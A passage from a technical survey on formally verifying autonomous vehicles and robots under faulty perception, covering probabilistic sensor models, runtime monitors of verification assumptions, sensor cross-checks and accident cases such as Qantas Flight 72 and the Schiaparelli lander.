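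Their correction system picks the riskiest of the possible states in R and gives the controller the output that a perfect module would produce in that state. To prove this is safe, they assume that any command that keeps one state in R also keeps every less risky state in R. This is reasonable for the distance to the car in front, since braking that is hard enough at 10 metres is also hard enough at 15.

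It works less well for steering. A car near the left edge of its lane has to steer right, but the same command takes a car near the right edge out of the lane. Miao and colleagues measure risk by weighted closeness to unsafe states. They chose the weights by trial and error to satisfy the assumption, but no choice of weights can remove this conflict. The proof therefore has a gap for steering whenever the camera's uncertainty is large enough that the car could be near either edge.

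The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, and a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle in front. One network detected the vehicle and another detected the lane. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, six weather settings and three steering controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. When the car relied on the networks, the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, but all 45 with fog or rain ended in a collision or with the car outside its lane.

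Miao and colleagues learned the reverse map from data instead of computing it from a proven contract. They trained a neural network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs, collected in three hours of simulated driving, to return a range of possible states. On new scenarios, this range contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased the average time to finish them by 2.8% compared with perfect perception.

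The logs of the other 12 showed moments when the true state was outside the learned range. The theorem did not apply to these runs because its premise was false. But at a breach rate of 8.8%, a run of only 50 cycles would contain about four breaches, so many of the successful runs probably contained breaches too. The results also depend strongly on the steering controller. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and six of 15 with the third. The breaches explain why the proof did not cover the failures, but whether they led to an accident seems to have depended on the controller as well.

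### A sensor that returns a set

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of map in a verification tool for scenarios with several vehicles. A sensor in Verse takes the true state of all the vehicles and returns the set of observations an agent might receive. The agent can change mode, for example by starting to change lanes, if at least one observation in the set satisfies the condition for that change. The tool then computes all the positions the vehicles could reach and checks them against the safety requirements.

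In one example, a car may change lanes if the vehicle in front is between 6 and 8 metres ahead. If the sensor can be off by half a metre, the lane change can start at any true distance between 5.5 and 8.5 metres. The verifier has to cover all of these starting points, so the region the car could reach grows.

In a three-car scenario on straight lanes, this noise increased the verification time from 6.2 to 7.8 seconds. On curved lanes, the scenario was unsafe even with exact sensing. The tool found the violation after exploring four combinations of modes with the exact sensor, and it found it in the first combination with the noisy sensor.

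The user chooses the half-metre bound, and nothing in the example derives it from a camera. The bound also covers only errors in position. To cover missed detections, the user would have to add "no vehicle" to the set of possible observations. If every set included it, the verifier would have to consider runs in which the car never reacts to the vehicle in front.

### A confusion matrix as a sensor model

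A contract treats every permitted output alike, however rare it is. The alternative is to estimate how often each output occurs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for TaxiNet, a neural network that helps guide an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line.

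They divided the distances and angles into a few classes each and ran the network on 11,108 test images with known true values. They counted the results in a *confusion matrix*, which has a row for each true class and a column for each estimated class. Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For example, if the aircraft points left in 1,000 images and the network estimates "left" in 950, "straight" in 45 and "right" in 5, the probabilities are 95%, 4.5% and 0.5%.

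These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Each cycle of the model has three steps:

1. The model draws an estimate at random, using the row for the aircraft's true position and heading.
2. The controller picks a steering command from the estimate.
3. The equations of motion determine the next true position and heading.

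A probabilistic model checker can then calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway within a given number of cycles. This doesn't require analysing the inside of the network.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) combines such a model with a contract-like premise. For TaxiNet, it computes which sequences of estimates the rest of the system can safely receive. Because this premise involves only the estimates, a program can check it on board, and the model includes a monitor that aborts when the estimates violate it.

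The accuracy of the calculated probability depends on the test images. If these come from sunny days, the result applies only to sunny days. A row with few images also gives an unreliable estimate. If the images come from normal operation, the rows for an aircraft far from the centre line, where an error is most dangerous, are likely to have the fewest.

Păsăreanu and colleagues made one matrix for the distance estimate and another for the heading estimate. A model that draws from the two separately treats the errors in distance and heading as independent in a given state, so it underestimates how often a single cause, such as glare, spoils both estimates together. The same problem arises with several sensors that share a weakness.

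### When one bad frame follows another

The Markov chain also draws a new estimate in each cycle without regard to earlier errors, so errors in successive frames are independent if the true state stays the same. Real camera errors are not independent in this way. Like the stain on the coffee robot's lens, a shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next.

Whether errors are independent can greatly change the answer. Suppose the network is wrong in 5% of frames, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway if three frames in a row are wrong. The errors could be independent, or they could come in bursts, with a 90% chance of error after a wrong frame and about a 0.53% chance after a correct one. In the second case, bursts last ten frames on average, and the overall error rate is still 5%.

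| | Independent errors | Errors in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong frames | 5% | 5% |
| Probability that three particular frames in a row are all wrong | 0.0125% | 4.05% |
| Probability of leaving the taxiway within 1,000 frames | 11% | 99% |
| Probability that 100 frames in a row are all correct | 0.6% | 56% |

Both versions have the same confusion matrix, because the matrix contains only counts of frames, not their order. A verifier who uses it with the independence assumption calculates an 11% risk of leaving the taxiway for an aircraft that is almost certain to leave it.

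Assuming that errors are independent can also make a system look worse than it is. The last row of the table applies to tasks that need a long error-free stretch, such as those in the proofs about failures that stop for long enough. Bursts leave longer gaps between errors, so these tasks succeed far more often than the independent model predicts. Whether assuming independence is cautious therefore depends on the property.

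*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) removes part of the problem by building a separate probability model for each environment condition and then combining the results. Suppose 90% of taxi runs take place in good light, where 1% of frames are wrong, and 10% in low sun, where 41% are wrong. The overall error rate is again 5%, and a single matrix gives a probability of 0.0125% that three particular frames in a row are wrong. With separate matrices, the probability is 0.0001% in good light and 6.9% in low sun. The weighted average is about 0.69%, 55 times the single-matrix figure.

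This works for conditions that the engineers have identified and that last for the whole run. It does not capture a burst that begins when the aircraft passes a wet patch on the ground. To include such bursts, the modeller could add a variable for whether the network is currently in one and estimate its probabilities from continuous recordings, since a shuffled collection of images cannot provide them.

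### Intervals for probabilities that nobody knows exactly

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step method for dealing with two other weaknesses of the confusion matrix: it comes from a limited sample, and the system may later operate in a different environment.

1. *Abstraction*: They divide the states into small tiles and record the perception errors in each. From these data, they compute a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate, instead of a single value.
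2. *Verification*: A model checker assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and calculates a lower limit on the chance that a run succeeds.
3. *Validation*: They collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the probabilities there lie within the old intervals.

The first two steps give a nested guarantee that, with a stated confidence in the training data, a run succeeds with at least a stated probability. The confidence is that the training sample was not misleading. Even then, a run can fail, which is why success is only given a probability.

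In the first test, a simulated agent had to get within two units of a target in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. Using intervals with 95% confidence, the model checker calculated a success probability of at least 69% from the farthest starting point and 84% from the nearest. All simulated runs in the original environment succeeded, so a low guaranteed probability can come from a coarse model rather than a dangerous system. In a separate comparison, narrowing the tiles from 1 unit to 0.75 raised the guaranteed probability from 3.6% to 69.5%.

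Peper and colleagues then shifted the agent's estimates by a constant amount to represent new environments. Validation gave the original environment a confidence of 65 to 78% in four trials, and each of ten shifted environments a confidence of 0. In those ten, the agent succeeded in between 2.5% and 50.5% of runs. They left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the model. The method therefore detected changes that made at least about half of the runs fail, but the test did not establish whether it detects a slight deterioration.

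The validation figure is also a median over all the tiles. Peper and colleagues chose it because some tiles have so little data that a worst-case figure would be uselessly low. But the median might not change much even if perception failed completely in 40% of the tiles, including all those next to the barrier, and a safety argument has to account for those tiles.

The second test used a learned vision module. A car in a valley has to build up momentum to climb a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from noisy images, while the controller receives the exact speed. The published results include a guaranteed success probability of 99.91% from two starting states. In both, the car is already close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed, so it needs only about three or four steps, which is much easier than starting from the bottom of the valley.

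The test's 95% confidence applies to each tile separately, because the algorithm as printed divides the permitted 5% error among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. The theorem requires all the intervals to be right at once, and with 1,008 tiles, some intervals may well be wrong.

Intervals do not remove the independence assumption either. Peper and colleagues draw a new environment at every time step, so their model does not cover fog that lasts for a whole run. In the example with bursts, the error probability after a wrong frame is 90%, which lies outside an interval around 5%.

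### Error bounds from ranked errors

*Conformal prediction*, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns test data into an error bound with a stated confidence. It works for any learned module and requires no knowledge of how the errors are distributed.

Suppose an engineer has 99 images that were not used to train the network, each with a known true distance. The engineer computes the network's error on each image and takes the 95th smallest, say 0.3 metres. The error on a new image is then at most 0.3 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

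The proof uses only symmetry. The new image brings the number of errors to 100. If the new image is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore a 95% probability that it is among the 95 smallest and so does not exceed the bound. In general, for n images and a confidence of 1 − α, the bound is the error in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. A confidence of 99.9% needs at least 999 images.

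This symmetry depends on the data being *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them would not change their probability. Independent images from a fixed set of conditions are exchangeable. If the 99 images come from summer and the new one from winter, they are not exchangeable, and the 95% no longer follows. Frames from one video are generally not exchangeable either, because neighbouring frames resemble each other more than distant ones. A million frames from a single drive may contain less information about the next drive than a hundred frames from a hundred drives.

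Even with exchangeable data, the bound is weaker than the Δp in the proof for the wheeled robot, because it may fail for 5% of images on average. The 95% is also an average over all states, so the bound could hold for 99% of daytime images but only 60% of night-time ones. Zheng and colleagues mention recent work that addresses this second weakness with conformal bounds that depend on the state.

The engineer can address the first by ranking whole runs instead of images. For each of 99 test runs, the engineer records the largest error, then takes the 95th smallest of these values as a bound. With a probability of at least 95%, every error in a new run stays within this bound. Errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. If the controller is safe for all errors within the bound, the whole run is safe with a probability of at least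 95%.

But the controller influences which images the camera takes. If the engineer uses the bound to make the controller more cautious, the vehicle follows different paths, and the old test runs are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. The engineer then has to collect new runs with the revised controller, or show that the bound also holds on the new paths.

### Combining proofs with simulations

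A vehicle may combine a learned module with sensors that do have specifications. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses a different kind of evidence for each part. A component's contract can rest on a machine-checked proof, random simulations or an explicit assumption, such as a manufacturer's promise. The tool combines the results into a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement, and lists the evidence for that bound.

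Their first example is a car that brakes automatically to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. It has a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of their three distance readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses machine learning and has no guarantee.

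If the radar's and the laser's guarantees both apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. If the camera's reading falls between the other two, it is accurate too. Otherwise, the median is the radar's or the laser's reading. This is the majority argument from Marzullo's work, with the camera as the one sensor that may be faulty. Vin and colleagues prove it with the proof assistant Lean. The proof covers 35% of the situations in their model, so they can use all their simulation time on the other 65%.

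After eight hours of simulation, this approach showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, eight hours of simulation gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. With the guarantees, 15 minutes was enough to exceed that bound.

The second example is a drone that must fly along a wall in wind without coming too close to the wall or the ground. It estimates its position by satellite navigation and by a method that uses a camera and motion sensors. The proof covers the 53% of situations in which satellite reception is good and the wind is light. After eight hours, the lower limit was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for simulation alone, both at 99.9% confidence.

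At 99.9% confidence, n random situations without a failure give a lower limit of 0.001^(1/n) on the probability of success, so a limit of 99.9% requires about 6,900 situations. Situations that the proof covers count as successes without simulation, so the same eight hours account for about twice as many. This roughly halves the remaining uncertainty, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

These limits apply to the simulated systems, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The difference is especially large for the cameras, because neither example runs a vision network on images. The car's simulated camera adds a small random error to the true distance, and this error does not grow in rain or snow. But the car depends on its camera in that weather. The simulated laser then sometimes reports too short a distance, and the radar may report too long a distance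 if the vehicle in front is narrow. When both happen at once, the median is the camera's reading.

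## Checking the assumption while the agent runs

A proof about an agent applies to a run only if the sensor assumption holds in that run. A *monitor* is a program that observes the running system and reports violations of an assumption. What it can detect depends on the form of the assumption and on what it can compare the sensor readings with.

### What a finite record can settle

Even a monitor that could check every reading against the true state of the world would have only a finite record at any moment.

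| Assumption | What refutes it | What the monitor must store |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading is right (□c) | One wrong reading | Nothing |
| Error bound | One reading too far from the true value | Nothing |
| Perception contract | One output that the contract forbids in the true state | Nothing |
| At most N wrong readings in the run | N + 1 wrong readings | A count |
| At most k wrong readings in any m cycles | k + 1 wrong readings within m cycles | The last m results |
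| Finitely many wrong readings (◇□c) | No finite record | – |
| Infinitely many right readings (□◇c) | No finite record | – |
| Independent errors with probability at most p | No finite record, but many errors make it implausible | Counts |

No finite record confirms any of these assumptions either, unless the run has a known end.

*Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) uses the standard definition, under which a property is *monitorable* if every finite record has some finite continuation that would settle whether the property holds. The assumption □c is monitorable because one wrong reading would settle it. The assumption ◇□c is not monitorable because, after any finite record and continuation, the sensor could still be right forever or wrong in every second cycle forever. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) list "always p" as monitorable, and "eventually always p" and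 "infinitely often p" as not monitorable.

*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) also classifies monitorable properties by which verdicts remain possible. For □c, only the negative verdict is ever possible, so a monitor can report a violation but can never confirm that the property holds.

An engineer who relies on ◇□c can make it checkable by naming a cycle after which no errors may occur. "No errors after cycle 1,000" is a safety property, and ◇□c holds exactly when such a statement is true for some cycle number. This method does not work for □◇c. *Adventures in Monitorability* (2019) reports Diekert and Leucker's proof that "infinitely many a's", which has the same form as □◇c, cannot be expressed as a countable union of monitorable properties.

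Another repair uses the earlier result that one long enough stretch of correct readings is often sufficient. The bottle robot, for example, needs 40 correct readings in a row. A finite record can show that such a stretch has occurred and, if the engineer adds a deadline, can also show that it did not occur in time.

The monitor has to test the assumption about probabilities statistically. If errors are independent and each reading has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of ten or more errors in 1,000 readings is at most about one in ten million. That many errors wouldn't contradict the assumption, but an engineer would be unwise to keep relying on it.

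### A monitor without the truth

A real monitor has to check a sensor reading against another sensor, a physical model or earlier readings, and each check relies on its own assumption. The monitor has no access to the true state. If it did, the agent could use that information instead of its sensors.

Suppose a wheeled robot never drives faster than 2 m/s and measures its position every tenth of a second with an error of at most 10 centimetres. Successive measurements can then differ by at most 40 centimetres, because the robot moves at most 20 centimetres between readings and the two errors add at most another 20. A larger jump proves that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, which could be a failed sensor or the robot sliding down a ramp at more than 2 m/s.

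This test does not detect a slowly growing error. An error that grows by 1 centimetre per cycle reaches 50 centimetres after five seconds, yet successive readings never differ by more than 21 centimetres.

Under Moses's definition of knowledge, a monitor knows that the assumption is false only if the assumption fails in every possible run that produces the same data. The rescue robot has a single sensor for humans, and a missed human produces the same data as an empty square, so a monitor that receives only this data cannot detect the miss.

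### One description for the proof and the monitor

The cruise control example showed that restrictions on the possible percepts make verification faster but can hide a fault. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, proposed writing the restrictions once and using them both as the environment model for the model checker and as the monitor on the real system. If the monitor detects a sequence of events that the model excludes, the operator knows that the proof no longer applies.

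Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, added a simple language for the restrictions. It has three kinds of rule:

- *When*: the car perceives that the driver is accelerating only when it also perceives that accelerating is safe.
- *Before*: the car perceives that the driver is accelerating before it first perceives that it has reached the speed limit.
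- *Cause*: the command to open a camera mast leads to the percept that the mast is open.

A compiler turns these rules into a *trace expression*, a formula that describes the permitted sequences of events. An event occurs when a percept appears or disappears, or when the agent acts. Each permitted event turns the expression into a new one, which describes what may follow. If the current expression does not allow an event, the monitor reports a violation.

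The expression for the "when" rule above has three states. With neither percept present, only "safe" may appear. With "safe" alone, either percept may change. With both present, only "driver accelerates" may disappear. Events arrive one at a time, so their order matters. If the road becomes unsafe and the driver releases the pedal in the same cycle, the monitor raises an alarm only if it receives the road event first.

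With the "when" and "before" rules, the model checker verified that once the car believes accelerating is safe, it always later believes either that accelerating is safe or that it is braking. The check took 2,947 states and about four and a half minutes, compared with 7,378 states and 12 minutes without the rules. The monitor took about half a millisecond per event, and this did not increase over a record of about 500 events.

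The "before" rule seems to be a mistake. It requires the driver to have accelerated before the car reaches its speed limit. Ferrando and colleagues justify it by saying that a car must have accelerated to reach the limit, but in ordinary use the cruise control can do this while the driver's foot is off the pedal. The verification left out these runs. A monitor would report the first one that occurred on a test drive, and the engineers could then correct the rule and repeat the verification.

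The other case study was a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, which patrols four points and moves its mast and arm. The model checker ran out of memory without rules, but with them it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. Ferrando and colleagues then made the mast fail to open. The "cause" rule requires the percept "mast open" to be the next relevant event, but the absence of a percept is not an event, so the monitor reported the failure only when the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels. If the rover had waited for the mast, the monitor would have reported nothing. A rule with a deadline, such as "the mast is open within five seconds", would avoid this, provided the monitor also receives clock events.

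These monitors receive percepts, which can be wrong. If an obstacle sensor misses a wall and reports "safe" while the driver accelerates, the sequence satisfies the "when" rule and the monitor reports no violation. The method can therefore check assumptions about how percepts relate to one another and to the agent's actions. A premise such as correct_sensors, which relates the agent's beliefs to the world, needs a different kind of evidence.

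### Sensors that check one another

A vehicle with several sensors can supply some of that evidence. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, studied Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo makes separate lists of obstacles from its laser, camera and radar data, then combines them into a fourth list. For each of the six pairs of lists, three tests check whether the number, positions and types of obstacles agree in the area that both cover. Positions may differ by up to 2.5 metres.

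A failed test shows that at least one of the two lists is probably wrong, but not which. If the laser and the radar agree with each other but not with the camera, the camera is probably wrong. Marzullo's intervals rely on the same majority argument and have the same weakness, which is that sensors can agree and still be wrong, for example when the laser and the camera both miss a pedestrian.

A guarantee from the monitor depends on what one assumes about its tests, because that assumption determines how many faults they can identify. If a test fails whenever either list is faulty, the 18 tests can identify any combination of up to five faults. If a test may pass when both lists are faulty, the limit falls to three. If a test may pass whenever anything is faulty, the tests can't identify any faults.

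Antonante and colleagues compared three ways to find the faults from the test results:

- The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the results.
- The probabilistic method uses estimated rates of missed faults and false alarms to find the most probable set.
- The learned method trains a neural network on examples with known faults.

The probabilistic method multiplies the chances that each list lets the test pass. Suppose a faulty list makes the test fail 90% of the time and a correct one does so 2% of the time. The test then has a 96% chance of passing if both lists are correct, 9.8% if one is faulty and 1% if both are. But if both lists lack the same pedestrian, the test will almost certainly pass, so a pass is much weaker evidence against a shared failure than the formula implies.

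The experiments used simulated drives with obstacles such as an overturned lorry, a hidden pedestrian and two turkeys. The probabilistic method correctly classified 93.3% of all possible faults as present or absent. A simple rule that always attributes the fault to the sensor the designer considers less reliable reached 92.4%. The difference is 24 of 2,640 classifications, from 165 test samples with 16 possible faults each. Accuracy also overstates how well these methods detect faults, because most possible faults are absent at any given moment. The probabilistic method found only about 67% of the faults that were present, and about 85% of the faults it reported were real.

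Deciding whether a proof still applies only requires knowing whether there is *any* fault. The simple rule and the deterministic method got this right in 89% of samples. The probabilistic method got it right in 77%, because it sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. More elaborate inference helped to locate a fault but was less accurate at detecting whether there was one.

These figures are for 2022 detectors in a simulator, and better detectors would change them. Two newer ideas from the previous section could supplement such tests: the validation step of Peper and colleagues (2025) and the proposal by Zheng and colleagues (2026) that each perception module report evidence.

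### Confidence in several assumptions at once

A proof usually has several assumptions, and a monitor may be unsure about each. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) give each assumption its own monitor, which outputs a probability that the assumption holds. They adjust the outputs on test data so that, ideally, an assumption holds in 80% of the cases in which its monitor outputs 0.8. Then they combine the outputs.

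If the proof needs both A₁ and A₂, the simplest way to combine the monitors' confidences is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The proof shows that the system is safe whenever both assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that both hold. A combined monitor that never overestimates the probability that both hold therefore never overestimates the probability of safety.

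The product is exact only for independent assumptions and perfectly calibrated monitors. Ruchkin and colleagues remark that treating assumptions as independent is cautious unless their violations share a cause. This is true for redundant sensors, where one working sensor is enough but a shared cause, such as the earlier power dip, can disable them all. When *both* assumptions must hold, a shared cause has the opposite effect. If each holds with a probability of 90%, independence gives 81%, but if they always fail together, the correct figure is 90%, so the product is too cautious. The product is slightly too high if the violations never coincide, because the probability that both assumptions hold is then 80%.

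Small errors in the individual monitors also add up. Suppose the product of the two monitors' outputs is x, and each output may be off by up to e. Neither output can be below x, so each assumption holds with probability at least x − e. If the assumptions are independent given x, both hold with probability at least (x − e)². For x = 0.9 and e = 0.05, this lower bound is only about 0.72.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on the simulated car that must build momentum to climb a hill, and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. In each case, one monitor estimated whether the system was in a state the proof covered, and the other checked whether recent observations fitted the model of its motion. The combined monitor assigned higher confidence to a random moment from a successful run than to one from a failed run 78% of the time for the car and 82% for the underwater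 vehicle. The figures for the better single monitor were 70% and 80%.

In both cases, however, the combined monitor was about 18 percentage points too high in the range of outputs where it was most overconfident. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final judgment of safety.

A warning is also more useful when the assumptions closely match the real danger. When the assumptions failed, the car succeeded in only 18% of runs and the underwater vehicle in 6%, so a violation usually meant a failed run. By contrast, a robot in an empty hall could repeatedly violate its error bound without hitting anything, and most of its alarms would be needless.

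### After the alarm

An alarm helps only if the system can respond to it. Ruchkin and colleagues mention a backup controller, a recovery manoeuvre and a call for human help. A backup controller is usually simpler than the main one, and engineers can verify it more thoroughly. The backup must work without the failed sensor and be able to keep the system safe from the state in which it takes over. Full braking meets the first condition for a car because it needs no position reading, but a controller that uses the faulty position sensor to drive a robot home fails that condition.

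The second condition sets a deadline for the alarm. The wheeled robot at the start of this account hit a wall after one wrong reading at 2 m/s, so even a perfect monitor would have been too late if it raised the alarm at the end of that cycle. If the alarm can take 0.3 seconds, the robot needs a distance of 1.97 metres, instead of 1.31, when the wrong readings begin. This comes from the same formula as before, with 0.3 seconds in place of the cycle time.

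For a car that keeps its speed v until it brakes, the obstacle must be farther away than

vτ + v²/2b

when the fault begins, where τ is the delay from the fault to the start of braking and b is the braking power. Antonante and colleagues ran their tests every 0.3 seconds. Suppose that switching controllers and applying the brakes takes another 0.2 seconds, that a human needs five seconds to take over and brake, and that b is 6 m/s²:

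| Response | Delay | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Distance needed at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake after one failed test | 0.5 s | 13 m | 90 m |
| Brake after three failed tests in a row | 1.1 s | 19 m | 108 m |
| Hand over to a human | 5.3 s | 61 m | 234 m |

If the vehicle stops only after three failed tests in a row, it travels farther before stopping but avoids many needless stops. At one test every 0.3 seconds, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would cause 12 emergency stops per hour if every failed test triggered one, which would be dangerous on a motorway. Three false alarms in a row would occur about once in nine years of driving if they were independent, but they may come in bursts, as camera errors do.

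Antonante and colleagues measured how much warning the monitor gave in a simulated drive towards a deer. The radar detected the deer, the camera did not, and the monitor raised the alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Since a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time, the car could have held its speed and started to brake as late as 0.7 seconds before the collision. In ten further runs in different light and weather, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms. In some of the real accidents in the next section, no alarm came in time.

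In the deer scenario, the alarm also stopped before the danger had passed. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view. The laser and the camera both missed it, so their lists agreed and the tests passed. A car that returned to its main controller as soon as the alarm ended would have accelerated towards the deer. The backup controller therefore has to keep control until the system can account for the obstacle, for example because a working sensor has covered the place where it was.

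An engineer can include the monitor and the backup controller in the model and prove that the whole system is safe. Such a proof allows the main sensors to fail any number of times, but it still assumes that every dangerous sensor error triggers an alarm within τ and that the alarm lasts long enough. If the deer had first appeared where only the laser and the camera could detect it, and both had missed it, this assumption would have been false from the start.

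## Where the assumption failed in aircraft, spacecraft and cars

Accident investigators often reconstruct what the sensors reported, how the software responded and what the machine was really doing, so their reports show how sensor assumptions fail in practice. Engineers checked most of the systems in this section with reviews, simulations and tests rather than formal verification, so the cases are evidence about the assumptions but not about the theorems. Few of the designers stated their assumption as a premise. More often they built it into the software as a waiting time or a default value.

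### Qantas Flight 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The drop injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the dive to a filter for the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wings. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight computers push the nose down.

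Three units supplied the angle. The computers read all three values every 40 milliseconds and applied these rules:

- *Rejection*: if a value differs from the median of the three by more than a threshold for over 1 second, ignore that unit for the rest of the flight.
- *Normal use*: take the average of units 1 and 2, and limit how fast the result may change.
- *Memory*: if unit 1 or unit 2 differs too much from the median, keep using the last good angle for 1.2 seconds.
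- *Return*: when the 1.2 seconds are over, accept the current average of units 1 and 2 once, without limiting the change or comparing the values with unit 3. Then go back to normal use.

The computers used the median for most other quantities. Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack because the sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the median would then be wrong even if the sensor on the left was correct.

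Airbus later reconstructed the first dive in a simulator:

| Time since the first spike began | Unit 1 | Angle that the computer used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | First spike | 2.3°, from memory |
| Less than 1 s | Normal again | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| About 1.6 s | Normal again | Falling gradually from 26° |

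Neither spike lasted a full second, so the computer never rejected unit 1. When the angle appeared to be 26 degrees, two protective functions together moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. The captain's pull on the sidestick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it began climbing back to its altitude. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

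A larger sensor error would have done less harm, because if the average of units 1 and 2 had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a mode without the function that contributed 4 of the 10 degrees. Unit 2 read 2.3 degrees, so unit 1 would have had to read more than 57.7.

The filter coped with spikes that ended quickly and with faults that lasted. Between those two cases, it relied on the unwritten assumption that if a unit had a spike and the computer did not reject the unit, its readings would be right again exactly 1.2 seconds after the spike began. Even a strict limit on the number of wrong readings in a window may not guarantee this. The 1.2 seconds contain 30 readings, so a limit of one wrong reading in any 30 allows errors at positions 0 and 30, and the filter's rules let the second error into the calculation unchecked. (The spikes on the flight each lasted several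 readings.) The designer has to test a limit against the algorithm that will rely on it, because the spacing of errors can matter more than their number.

Earlier faults in Unit 1 did little to reveal this weakness. The unit had been sending spikes for two minutes before the first dive, and the filter had stopped nearly all of them. In 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft had caused false stall warnings for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path.

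The limit on the number of faulty units held throughout the flight, because units 2 and 3 worked normally. Airbus told the ATSB that it had assumed the algorithm was robust to any problem in a single unit, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had formally stated this in the specification or the safety assessment. That assumption is a claim about the algorithm, so someone could have checked it. The safety assessment identified only one way for wrong data to cause such a dive, which was two units failing together, and put its probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The aircraft type then had one such event in 28 million flight hours, or about 36 per billion hours, and a single unit caused it. One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but it refutes the claim that a single unit could not cause the dive.

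The functional requirements for the aircraft's flight controls were already based on formal methods, and engineers used them to build simulation models. The ATSB doubts that the automated safety analysis tools of the day would have helped find the fault, because they worked from lists of known failure modes and the unit's maker did not know of this one. Many of the spikes arose when the unit sent the value of one quantity under the label of another, but the exact cause of the fault remains unknown.

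A model checker that allows arbitrary readings from one unit needs no such list. Dennis and colleagues treated the rescue robot's percepts this way. The filter is small, and the property to check is simply that the angle in use stays close to the true one as long as two units are right. The ATSB didn't name a tool, but it similarly concluded that engineers could probably have found the fault by systematically examining every type of input in each mode, especially at the transitions between modes.

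Airbus had added the 1.2-second memory to fix an earlier problem. During a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991, units 2 and 3 were both temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected unit 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the filter to deal with this shared error, but the redesign made it vulnerable to a single faulty unit. After the accident, Airbus removed the memory and added a check that rejects a unit whose values oscillate. Until that change was ready, it told crews to switch off a unit that showed the associated fault message. When the same type of failure occurred on another A330 in December 2008, the crew switched off the faulty unit after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive.

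### Schiaparelli: one second of saturation

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016. During the descent, its software tracked the lander's orientation by adding up the turning rates from a rotation sensor, because no sensor measured orientation directly. A radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt to calculate the altitude.

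According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), the parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 km/h. The lander began to swing, and its rotation exceeded the largest rate the sensor could measure. The sensor set a saturation flag, and while the flag was set, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at that maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth.

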